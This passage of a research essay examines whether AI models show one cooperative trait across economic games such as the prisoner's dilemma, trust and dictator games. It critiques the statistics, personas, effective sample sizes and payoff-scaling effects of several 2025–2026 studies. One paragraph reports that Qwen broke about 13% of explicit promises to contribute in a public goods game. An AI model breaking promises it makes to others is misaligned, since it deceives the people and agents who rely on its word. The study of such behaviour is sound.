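The models were fairly similar in coordination (matching the other player's choice when both benefit from a match) and strategic depth (reasoning several steps ahead about what others will do). They differed enormously in cooperation and trust, so these are the behaviours where a common trait could show up.

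The cooperation score can't show by itself that such a trait exists. Affonso sometimes describes the score as the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the supplementary tables show that it averages ten games. Averaging them assumes that they measure the same thing, which is the question here. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and one is the El Farol bar problem, in which players decide whether to visit a bar that is worth going to only if fewer than 60% of them turn up. It's hard to say which choice in that game is cooperative.

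### Do trust and cooperation rise together?

Affonso reports that trust and cooperation vary together. This holds at the extremes, where OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had the lowest score on both, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest trust score and the third-highest cooperation rate (70.4%). The averages for the seven developers fit this pattern less closely.

| Developer | Models | Cooperation | Trust |
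|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2% | 0.57 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4% | 0.45 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8% | 0.41 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3% | 0.40 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9% | 0.59 |

Across these seven rows, the correlation between cooperation and trust is about 0.1, but without Meta it is about 0.8. The result therefore depends on one model, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, which rarely cooperated but had a higher trust score than the average Anthropic model. Seven averages are too few to settle the question. A correlation across developers also may not hold among one developer's models, just as a correlation across countries may not hold among the citizens of one country.

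We might also expect some models to trust without cooperating, because a selfish model, like a selfish person, could send money as an investment, especially in the one of the three trust games that lasted ten rounds with the same partner.

### Are bargaining demands unrelated to cooperation?

Affonso calls cooperation and aggressiveness in negotiation "orthogonal", meaning uncorrelated. The evidence comes from the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands fell between 32% and 51% whatever their cooperation rate. Affonso says a model that cooperates 70% of the time doesn't demand less than others.

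But the models that cooperated about 70% of the time were among the nine that played only against fixed strategies, not other models. Of the 16 models that did play each other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated most, at 56.8%, so these games can't show how a model that cooperates 70% of the time bargains with another model.

A narrow range of demands isn't evidence of a zero correlation either. If demands rose steadily from 32% for the most cooperative model to 51% for the least, the correlation would be close to −1. Other details in the paper suggest a correlation in this direction. Anthropic's models, which cooperated most on average, demanded 32% to 41%, in the lower half of the range. They offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less and demanded more.

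I think demands vary much less than cooperation and may be weakly related to it. Even a clear relationship would be hard to interpret, because a model may demand only 35 tokens out of generosity or to avoid ending up with nothing.

### The same rate from different players

How often a model cooperates depends on both its own tendencies and its partners' behaviour. To separate the two, Affonso calculates how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. The last column of the table gives the average of these two rates, which is roughly how often the model would cooperate with partners who cooperated half the time.

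| Model | Overall rate | After cooperation | After defection | With half-cooperative partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 18% |
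| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

Overall cooperation rates don't show how models respond to their partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 14B have nearly the same overall rate, but Haiku responds sharply to its partner's last move and Ministral much less so. LLaMA cooperates more with partners who have just defected, which fits no sensible strategy.

Some of the differences between models are also smaller in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 32 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Opus played only against fixed strategies, and its partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 50% for Haiku. With equally cooperative partners, the gap would be about 12 points. That adjustment may go too far, since a model that starts by cooperating,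 as Opus always did, gets more cooperation back from strategies such as tit-for-tat. Still, much of the gap could come from the difference in partners.

Affonso uses the two conditional rates to sort models into types. "Strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate after cooperation but rarely after defection. "Grudge-holders", such as the Gemini 3 models, also cooperate after cooperation but almost never after defection. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, hardly ever cooperate with anyone.

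I doubt that the models classed as grudge-holders hold grudges. A perfect tit-for-tat player never cooperates right after a defection, so these rules would class it as a grudge-holder, even though it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. A player with a real grudge would keep defecting after its partner returned to cooperation, which would lower its cooperation rate in the "after cooperation" column. The boundary between the types is also unclear, since GPT-4.1 meets the stated thresholds for a grudge-holder but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

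### What happens in the last round

The final round separates models more clearly. In rounds one to nine, a selfish player may cooperate so that its partner will keep cooperating. No rounds follow round ten, so cooperating then only lowers the player's own payoff, as it does in the one-shot games that researchers use with people.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth rounds, which were the last. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 61% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate barely changed (56% and 57%). GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 0.5% of last rounds, but its rate had been below 3% in every earlier round.

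Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 are well above average in overall cooperation and GPT-5 Nano is last, but the three are almost tied when ranked by what they do once cooperating can no longer raise their own payoff. This resembles what Dreber and colleagues found in people, where generosity predicted cooperation only when cooperating didn't pay in the long run.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models which keep cooperating value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not be reasoning backwards from the end of the game. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to check whether the models know that defection earns more in the last round. The estimates for the powerful models are also rough, because each model played each strategy only once in each game. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 79%, so its lead over the other three powerful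 Claude models, which scored 69% to 71%, could be due to chance. The last-round difference between 57% and zero is far too large to explain that way.

### A factor analysis of playing style

Affonso includes a factor analysis of how models play each game, not of cooperation. The measures include how predictable a model's choices are, how often it repeats its favourite option, what it does in the first round and how much its play changes at the end. The first component explains 24.8% of the variance and the second 10.1%. According to the paper, this is consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence.

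The first component is probably real. Five measures in each of 38 games would make 190 measures for only 25 models, and random numbers in a table that size would produce a first component explaining about 7% or 8% of the variance. But a model that always cooperates is as predictable as one that always defects, so a component built from measures like these could give the two similar scores. That means it isn't evidence of a dimension of prosociality.

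As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a factor analysis of AI models' cooperation scores across different games. The nearest substitute is to calculate the correlations between games from a study that reports results for the same models in several games.

### Eight models in six games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested one ordinary model and one reasoning model from each of four developers. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The eight models played one-shot versions of six of the games used in the 2014 study of the cooperative phenotype, with 100 trials of each.

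The table covers three of the developers. The dictator column gives the average share of the money handed over, and the ultimatum column gives the average smallest share the model would accept. The other columns show how often the model cooperated or paid to punish in 100 trials.

| Model | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Group fund | Ultimatum | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
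|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 | 10% | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 | 7% | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 | 9% | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3 | 2 | 8% | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 | 10% | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 | 22% | 79 | 100 |

Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma also contributed more to the fund. The correlation is 0.99 across the eight models, including the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated in 93% to 100% of trials in both games. Because four models cooperated nearly always and four seldom or never, the correlation shows only that the same four were cooperative in both games. If the four cooperators in each game had been picked at random, they would have matched one time in 70.

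The figure also isn't comparable with the 0.2 or 0.25 typical of people, because a human score usually comes from one decision, while each score here is the average of 100 decisions, which removes nearly all of the noise.

Giving in the dictator game is much less closely related to behavior in the other games, correlating at about 0.35 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.46 with the fund. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its money as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode gave 32% and cooperated in 96. In Levine's simple model, anyone who gives as a dictator should also contribute to the fund, which rules out DeepSeek-V3's pattern.

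DeepSeek-V3 may split money equally because that is the conventional answer to a question about splitting money, and do something closer to a calculation when the question looks like a strategic game. If so, the dictator game may be one of the worst single tests of the cooperative phenotype in language models, even though it belongs to the core of that phenotype in people.

Punishment doesn't follow cooperation in any simple way. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally cooperative, but when a partner had cheated them, GPT-4o punished it in 13 of 100 trials and Gemini in all 100. Across the six models in the table, second-party punishment correlates with contributions at about −0.1 and with third-party punishment at about 0.6. With only six models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.95. The results are therefore consistent with the separate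 punishment factor found in people, but they are too imprecise to rule out most alternatives.

Li and Shirado emphasise that reasoning models cooperate less, so differences in ability might explain the correlation between games. The eight models also form four closely related pairs, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

### When every model defects

More recent models can behave so alike that the correlation is impossible to calculate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players name a price and the lower one earns a bonus. In the one-shot versions, all six defected throughout, so there were no differences between models to correlate. The New Zealand project had a similar problem because 96% of people cooperated.

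Differences in instructions may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues gave the models selfish goals, whereas Affonso used no system prompt, the standing instructions that normally tell a model how to behave. A selfish goal tests whether a model can work out what serves it best, and a model that can do so will defect even if it would have cooperated without the instruction.

Cooperation returned when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules. The most effective changes were contracts, which let players agree on payments that depend on what each one does, and mediators, which players could let decide for them. Repeating the game also increased cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing. The models mostly justified cooperating by their own gain, so their cooperation under these rules is weak evidence of whether they would give up some of their own payoff to benefit someone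 else.

Cooperation may be harder to get in one game than in another, even when the temptation to defect is the same. In the *CoopEval* prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. In its public goods game, a player who contributes gives up half a point and each of two others gains half a point. In Levine's simple model, cooperating in either game requires a weight above 1/2 on the other players' points, so a player with one fixed weight would cooperate in both games or in neither. Yet *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which told models how similar their partner was to them, found that cooperation was hardest to get in the public goods game. It notes that earlier work, including *CoopEval*, had found the same with other ways of encouraging cooperation. One possible reason is that a contributor has to count on two other players instead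 of one.

Models behaved differently again in the stag hunt, which also fitted poorly with the other games in some of the human studies. They cooperated at high rates before receiving any information about how similar their partner was to them. Learning that the partner was unlike them made them avoid the risk of hunting the stag alone.

### Models that fail to cooperate when it pays

Defecting isn't always selfish, because AI models sometimes defect even when cooperating would earn them more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The reasoning models cooperated in every round under every condition. The non-reasoning models often defected, and they reacted to the partner's reputation, strategy and displayed emotion, none of which should matter in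 this game.

Greed can't explain the models' failures to cooperate in the harmony game, because a greedy player would cooperate. Spite could, but the models mostly cooperated with generous partners, and according to the paper they were probably matching what their partners did without recognising that cooperation was the best choice. If a model copies its partner in every game, its cooperation rates will be related across games for a reason unrelated to caring about others. The harmony game can therefore help detect confusion in AI models, as computer partners do in experiments with people. A study that correlates cooperation between games would be more convincing if it included a harmony game.

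Models that contribute similar amounts can also behave differently once they talk to each other. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gave six models 20 tokens each in a public goods game. Without communication, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cooperated in 96% to 100% of decisions, DeepSeek in 64%, Grok in 16% and Qwen in none. The ranking depends partly on the measure, since Gemini cooperated slightly less often than Claude but contributed more on average (12 tokens compared with 10).

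Grok and Qwen score similarly on this scale. But when the models could send messages, Qwen made 143 explicit promises to contribute and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok hardly deceived anyone, so a model that contributes little isn't necessarily dishonest. In the study of children described earlier, by contrast, honesty belonged to the same factor as giving and contributing.

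### One direction that changes several games

Researchers can inspect and change a language model's internal activity, so they can search for a common cause much more directly than is possible in people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*.

The researchers first asked the model to play the dictator game as a generous or a selfish person, changing a single word of the prompt. It gave 49% of the money as a generous person, 22% as a selfish one and 46% with no such instruction. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, some of which have a recognisable meaning, and picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts.

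Swapping these features' values between the prompts changed how much the model gave. Most of the effect came from 328 features that are also relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks. Under the generous prompt, setting these features to their "selfish" values reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 328 random features from the rest of the 2,048.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences into a single direction, called a steering vector, and pushed the model's activity along it in other games. Pushing towards generosity increased contributions to a group fund, offers in an ultimatum game and the amount sent in a trust game, and pushing the other way reduced them. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16% of its money, but it sent 43% when pushed towards generosity and 3% when pushed away from it.

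This is good evidence that one internal change can affect several cooperative choices in this model, but it is less clear that the change is in altruism. The same push towards generosity raised the smallest ultimatum offer that the model would accept, whereas Levine's theory predicts that a more altruistic player will accept smaller offers. A preference for equal shares would explain both the larger gifts and the refusals of low offers, and some of the features make the model more likely to produce words such as "split" and "equal". In people, how much someone gives is nearly unrelated to whether they refuse low offers, so this direction doesn't correspond to the human cooperation factor.

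A simpler possibility is that steering makes the model give larger numbers, which count as the generous or fair answers in all of these games. Zhang and colleagues found that steering didn't change the answers to three reasoning puzzles, which makes this less likely. But those puzzles each have one correct answer, and a question about how much to send doesn't, so steering could shift its answer more easily. A better check would be a game in which the generous answer is the smaller number, such as how much to take from a shared resource.

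The experiment also doesn't show why models differ from one another. The researchers found the direction by asking the model to play two characters, so it may represent what the model has learned about generous and selfish people. Having this direction doesn't make the model equally generous in every game. Without steering, the model gave 46% as a dictator but sent only 16% in the trust game, a gap much like the one in DeepSeek-V3.

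### What models say and what they do

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about themselves and used factor analysis to find five factors in the answers. It then collected 2,500 responses to 20 everyday prompts that invited the behaviour the questionnaire asked about. People's ratings of these responses didn't match the questionnaire scores well.

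*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar result for altruism. It measured whether 24 models associate good words with helping others, what they choose when forced to pick between their own interest and someone else's, and how altruistic they say they are. The models' descriptions of themselves diverged from their choices. By the paper's calculation, a sample of 24 models gives a 71% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The chance would be only about 20% for a correlation of 0.25, which is roughly the correlation found among people's cooperative choices.

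Given these results, questionnaires are a poor substitute for games when looking for a cooperation factor in AI models. In people, a questionnaire measure of honesty and humility weakly predicts how much someone gives in the dictator game, and friends' ratings help show whether people are flattering themselves. But a model that has learned to describe itself as helpful may describe itself that way regardless of what it does with money.

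Two other projects come closer to the design needed. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies seven one-shot tasks, including the dictator, public goods, trust and ultimatum games. It uses a model's choices under several wordings of a game to predict its choices under a new wording with the same payoffs, then compares these predictions with ones based on the new wording itself. The effect of wording needs to be understood before different games are compared, because if rewording one game changes a model's behaviour, a correlation between two games may depend on which wordings the researchers happened to pick.

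*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses three games and a separate set of tests to estimate a model's preferences and the imperfections in its decision-making at the same time. The method resembles the one Blanco and colleagues used with students, but allows for choices that don't match the model's preferences. The natural next step would be to estimate a model's preferences from two of the games and predict its choices in the third. If the predictions were accurate for many models, but not when researchers substituted another model's preferences, that would be better evidence of a stable disposition than any of the correlations above.

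## What counts as one subject when the players are AI models?

A study of people counts each person as one subject. With AI models, a researcher could count each model, each version of a model, each character a model plays, or each run of the same prompt. The choice affects how large the correlations between games are and what a factor behind them would mean.

Researchers have to choose what counts as one subject, because a correlation needs several subjects that differ from one another. Federiakin (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that developers can track a single model's progress on a benchmark, but psychometric methods need a sample of respondents.

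### Four possible populations

| One subject is | What differs between subjects | What a factor could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Size, training data and training methods | Some ways of building models raise cooperation in several games |
| A version of one model | Whatever the developer changed | Several behaviours changed over the same period |
| A model playing a character | The description of the character | The model links the description to several choices |
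| A single run | Chance, and anything earlier in the conversation | One choice influenced the next |

Counting each model as one subject is closest to what researchers do with people. But the New Zealand players were a sample of adults, and there is no fixed population of models to sample from. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models and explicitly declined to treat them as a random sample of any wider group. A factor found across models therefore describes the models in the study, and it may change when researchers add models from another developer.

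Successive versions of one model are a poor population for testing whether cooperativeness is one trait, because any two behaviours that change steadily across releases will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports such a change in the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models, which fell steadily from 50.3% to 1.5% over five releases.

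A researcher can get hundreds of subjects from one model by having it play different characters, or personas. If the model gives more in every game when playing someone kind, a factor analysis will find a cooperation factor. But this may show only that the model has learned that kind people are generous. It doesn't show that the model's choices without a persona are related across games.

The persona may also have little effect. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) sampled each persona's writing three times and calculated the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of all variation that comes from differences between personas. Averaged over seven features of the writing, it was 0.51 for the most consistent model and 0.17 for the least. More than four-fifths of the variation in the least consistent model's writing was therefore sampling noise.

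Repeated runs of one model are even less informative. If the model plays each game in a new conversation, its seventh dictator game is unrelated to its seventh public goods game, so the true correlation across runs is zero. If it plays both in one conversation, its earlier choice is part of the input for the later one, and it may repeat that choice. A factor found across those runs would then reflect carry-over within conversations.

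### Opposite correlations within and between models

Two behaviours can be positively correlated across models and negatively correlated within every model. Suppose three models each play a dictator game and a public goods game in the same conversation, with 100 points in each game, and do this three times. In the table, the first number is the gift and the second is the contribution to the fund.

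| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30 | 20, 20 | 30, 10 | 20, 20 |
| B | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| C | 70, 90 | 80, 80 | 90, 70 | 80, 80 |

Models that give more on average also contribute more, and the correlation across the three averages is 1. Within each model the correlation is −1, perhaps because a model that has given a lot in one game keeps more in the other. Treating all nine runs as separate subjects gives a correlation of 0.8.

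That last figure is a mixture. If both behaviours have the same share of their variance between models, the correlation across all the runs is

share between models × correlation between models + share within models × correlation within models

Here 90% of the variance is between models, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the models were noisier and only 50% of the variance were between them, the correlation would be zero. Pooling runs can therefore produce almost any correlation, depending on how much the runs vary.

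Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether languages that use a certain kind of affix also tend to use a certain kind of adposition (a word such as "in" or "to"). Its statistical model gives each language two components, one shared with its family and one specific to that language. The two features were clearly correlated across families, but the data could not show whether they were also correlated within families. A study of AI models could use the same method, grouping models by developer instead of languages by family.

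### How many independent models are there?

Models from one developer often share data and training methods, so a second model from the same company adds less information than a model from a new one. An effective sample size expresses this as the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise correlation. For two behaviours, it is approximately

number of models / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*₁ × *ICC*₂)

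where *m* is the size of the developer group that the average model belongs to, and each *ICC* is the intraclass correlation of one behaviour, this time with developers as the groups. Affonso's 25 models come in groups of 8, 6, 6, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so *m* is (64 + 36 + 36 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 25, or 5.72. If both intraclass correlations are 0.5, which is an assumption, the divisor is 2.18 and the effective sample is about 11.

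The table shows how much depends on that assumption. It uses the conventional 5% significance threshold. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.41, the average among cooperative choices in the 2014 study of people.

| Intraclass correlation of both behaviours | Effective sample | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.40 | 53% |
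| 0.23 | 20 | 0.44 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.60 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.81 | 12% |

An observed correlation of 0.41 would be barely significant with 25 unrelated models, and it would not be significant with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

The row for an intraclass correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable choice, but it may be too pessimistic for cooperation. The cooperation rates of the 25 models imply a correlation of about 0.23, although seven developers are too few to estimate it well. Bosnjakovic's data suggest higher values for other behaviours. In that study, models filled in blanks in short passages that tested for flattery, overconfidence and other tendencies. The spread between developers' averages was 0.84 to 2.09 times the spread between models from one developer. After adjusting for the small number of models behind each average (about three), this corresponds to an intraclass correlation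 of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Averaging each model's choices over many runs makes correlations between them easier to detect than with people. If single human choices have a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.41 between them would be about 0.59 without noise. That is still slightly below the 0.60 needed for statistical significance with an effective sample of 11.

More runs can't make up for having too few models. Bosnjakovic warns that several hundred answers from three or four models per developer make *p*-values smaller than they should be, because many of the answers are repeated measurements of the same models.

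Adding more models from the same companies doesn't help much either. If seven developers contributed equally and both intraclass correlations were 0.5, the effective sample could never exceed 28, however many models each developer released. Adding developers helps more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* included models from 17 developers, which would give an effective sample of about 20 instead of 11.

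Even counting developers can overstate the number of independent subjects, because one company may build on another's model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' weights and found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Grouping models by company would treat these two as unrelated.

### More games than models

Having more games than models creates another difficulty. Twenty-five models can differ from their average in at most 24 independent ways, so a correlation matrix for 38 games has at least 14 eigenvalues of exactly zero. Some games will look perfectly predictable from the others only because there are too few models to show otherwise. Maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting factor models, doesn't work on such a matrix.

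The first component also looks larger than it should when there are few subjects. If the 38 games were unrelated, it would explain about 2.6% of the variance with many subjects, but about 12% with only 25 unrelated models.

The study with 17 developers had an even more lopsided table, with 240 questionnaire items for 25 models. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, weighted each model's repeated runs so that together they counted as one subject, and got nearly the same five factors from a table of the models' averages. The factors also matched closely between two halves of the runs, but both halves contained the same 25 models. The match therefore shows that the models answered consistently, not that another 25 models would produce the same factors.

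Leaving out one developer at a time is a better test. Most of the factors hardly changed, but the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its loadings had a similarity of only 0.61 to the originals. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and Contreras required 0.95 to call two factors equivalent.

### Does a game measure the same thing in every model?

Even a large enough sample would not help if a game measured concern for others in one model and arithmetic in another. Researchers call the property they need measurement invariance. To see what it requires, add a baseline to the earlier equation for a game:

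score = baseline + loading × *F* + remainder

If the baseline and the loading are the same in two groups, a difference in average scores reflects a difference in the factor, *F*. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI models human tests, describes a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only the loadings to match. Researchers can then study what correlates with *F* in each group, but can't use the scores to tell which group has more of it.

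If DeepSeek-V3 gives generously in the dictator game only because an equal split is the conventional answer, its gift comes from a high baseline and is not evidence about *F*. A single score per model can't separate the baseline from *F*, so researchers have to change the game and see how each model responds.

### Changing the units of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten should make no difference to what a player chooses, because the best choice for any given preference stays the same. In Levine's simple model, for example, the player's own payoff and the other player's payoff both grow tenfold, so the same option still has the larger weighted sum.

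Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 pairs of agents from five models. (A sixth model brings the full data set to 12,000 pairs.) Each agent played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of the same model, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. The game was presented as a criminal interrogation, with penalties as payoffs. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000.

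The researchers also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table's last two columns show how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when told they were cooperative. At multipliers of 0.1 or less, no penalty was larger than 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Persona effect, multipliers up to 0.1 | Persona effect, larger multipliers |
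|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

When the units changed, every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain. Grok's lowest rate was below all of the other four models' rates, and its highest was above them all, so changing the units moves Grok from the least cooperative of the five models to the most.

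The models also moved in different directions. Six of the ten pairwise correlations between their response curves were negative. Averaging the models hides much of this, since the average rate varied by only 15 points across the scales.

Han and colleagues can't say why this happens. The biggest changes were at small scales, where the penalties are decimals. Decimals may be rarer in the text that models learn from. The story and the persona also stayed the same while the numbers changed, so they may have influenced the models more in some versions than in others.

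A model's sensitivity to the payoff scale differed between languages by a factor of about two. But the Chinese and Arabic prompts described penalties and then told the agents to maximise a reward, so the wording could have caused the difference.

The study used only one game, so it can't test whether loadings differ between models, but it does show that a model's baseline level of cooperation isn't fixed. If a researcher runs a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.06 and a public goods game with 20 tokens, the correlation between cooperation in the two games will partly reflect how each model handles small decimals.

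The persona results show a risk in using characters as subjects. Telling Qwen that it was cooperative made it defect far more often at every scale. In an interrogation, "cooperative" may suggest helping the police. If the same instruction made both models give more in a dictator game, giving and cooperating would correlate negatively across Qwen's personas and, at ordinary payoffs, positively across Gemini's. Separate factor analyses of the two models' personas would then give opposite results for the same two games.

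### Do human questionnaires keep their structure?

Questionnaires provide more direct evidence about loadings, because each one has many items and a known factor structure in people. The 2025 review *From Prompts to Constructs* concludes that factor models based on human data poorly fit language models' answers to personality questionnaires. More recent results are mixed and depend on whether the subjects are personas or models.

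Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 models to answer as 100 real Lithuanian employees, given only facts such as age, education and job. They compared the factors in the models' answers with those in the real employees' answers. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average similarity was 0.86, but it was still 0.76 when they shuffled the items so that any match was accidental. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

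Results were better on some other questionnaires and worse on others. All 30 models with a usable solution beat chance on a questionnaire about work performance, but only 16 of the 37 did on one about attitudes to change.

The personas were also too consistent. A general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance in their answers than in the employees' own. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest this may be because a model reduces a detailed profile to one broad impression, such as "hardworking", or reuses an answer it chose earlier in the same response. Either could also create a general factor of cooperativeness if personas played several games.

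The exaggeration varies, however. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compared 16 correlations between traits in people and in personas, and three recent models preserved 10 to 13 of them. The biggest exception was the correlation between two reflection tests, which use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. It was 0.36 in people and 0.88 to 0.97 across personas.

The number of factors can also depend on which model produces the answers. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models answered the same questionnaire about how students manage their own learning. The usual statistical rule gave four factors for Gemini's answers, five for Claude's and Mistral's, six for GPT's and seven for LLaMA's. If the number of factors differs between models, comparing their loadings makes little sense.

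Traits seem to be structured differently in AI models than in people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. They reduced each questionnaire to a score on the main dimension along which the models differed, and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in these 45 scores. In a table of random numbers of the same size, one component would explain about 8%.

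The component partly reflects how willing a model is to claim feelings and bodily sensations, and it doesn't correspond to a human trait. When the researchers asked models to answer as a typical human, disagreement decreased on many items, and a score that emphasised those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Models at the other end tended to agree with socially desirable statements. Ratings of the items' content explained only 22% of the differences in how strongly items related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear.

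This matters for games because the main dimension of the HEXACO questionnaire, which includes honesty-humility, correlated at 0.93 with the component. In people, honesty-humility is one of the best predictors of giving. In models, a correlation between HEXACO answers and giving might reflect only a link between denying having feelings and how much a model gives.

Changing the question format can remove the structure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with multiple-choice scenarios. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

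### A design that could work

In an interpretable factor analysis, each model would count as one subject, and the models would come from as many developers as possible. Two models from each of 30 developers would give an effective sample size of about 48 if the intraclass correlations are 0.5, which is enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 about 80% of the time. Researchers may have trouble finding 30 developers whose models don't derive from one another, so they should check for shared weights first.

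Eight choices would be enough if the researchers picked them in advance, for instance four ways of cooperating and four of punishing. In at least one cooperative choice, the generous answer should be the smaller number. Each model would play each game once, in a new conversation and without a persona.

Each game would come in many versions, with different wordings, payoff scales and languages, and every model would play them all. The versions need to differ substantially, because near-duplicate prompts add little information after the first (*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, 2025). Researchers could then score each model on one half of the versions and check whether the other half ranks the models in the same order.

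It would be most useful to vary how much the other players gain from each point a model gives up. This would show the exchange rate at which the model stops cooperating in each game. Unlike a cooperation rate, this exchange rate has the same meaning in every game. A model that puts a weight of 0.4 on other players' payoffs should stop cooperating when they gain less than 2.5 points for each point it gives up, whether it is playing a dictator game or contributing to a fund. If its exchange rate differs widely between games, a single weight doesn't describe the model, even if the models' rankings agree across games.

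The analysis would estimate correlations between models and within models separately, then repeat the between-model estimate with each developer left out in turn. A final test could use models released after the study, with the loadings fixed in advance. A factor that appeared across models but not within them would suggest that training tends to change several kinds of cooperation together, but it would not show that one process controls them all. If a factor appeared only within models, and only when the wording or payoff scale changed, it would most likely come from the format of the games.

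## Could general capability explain the pattern among AI models?

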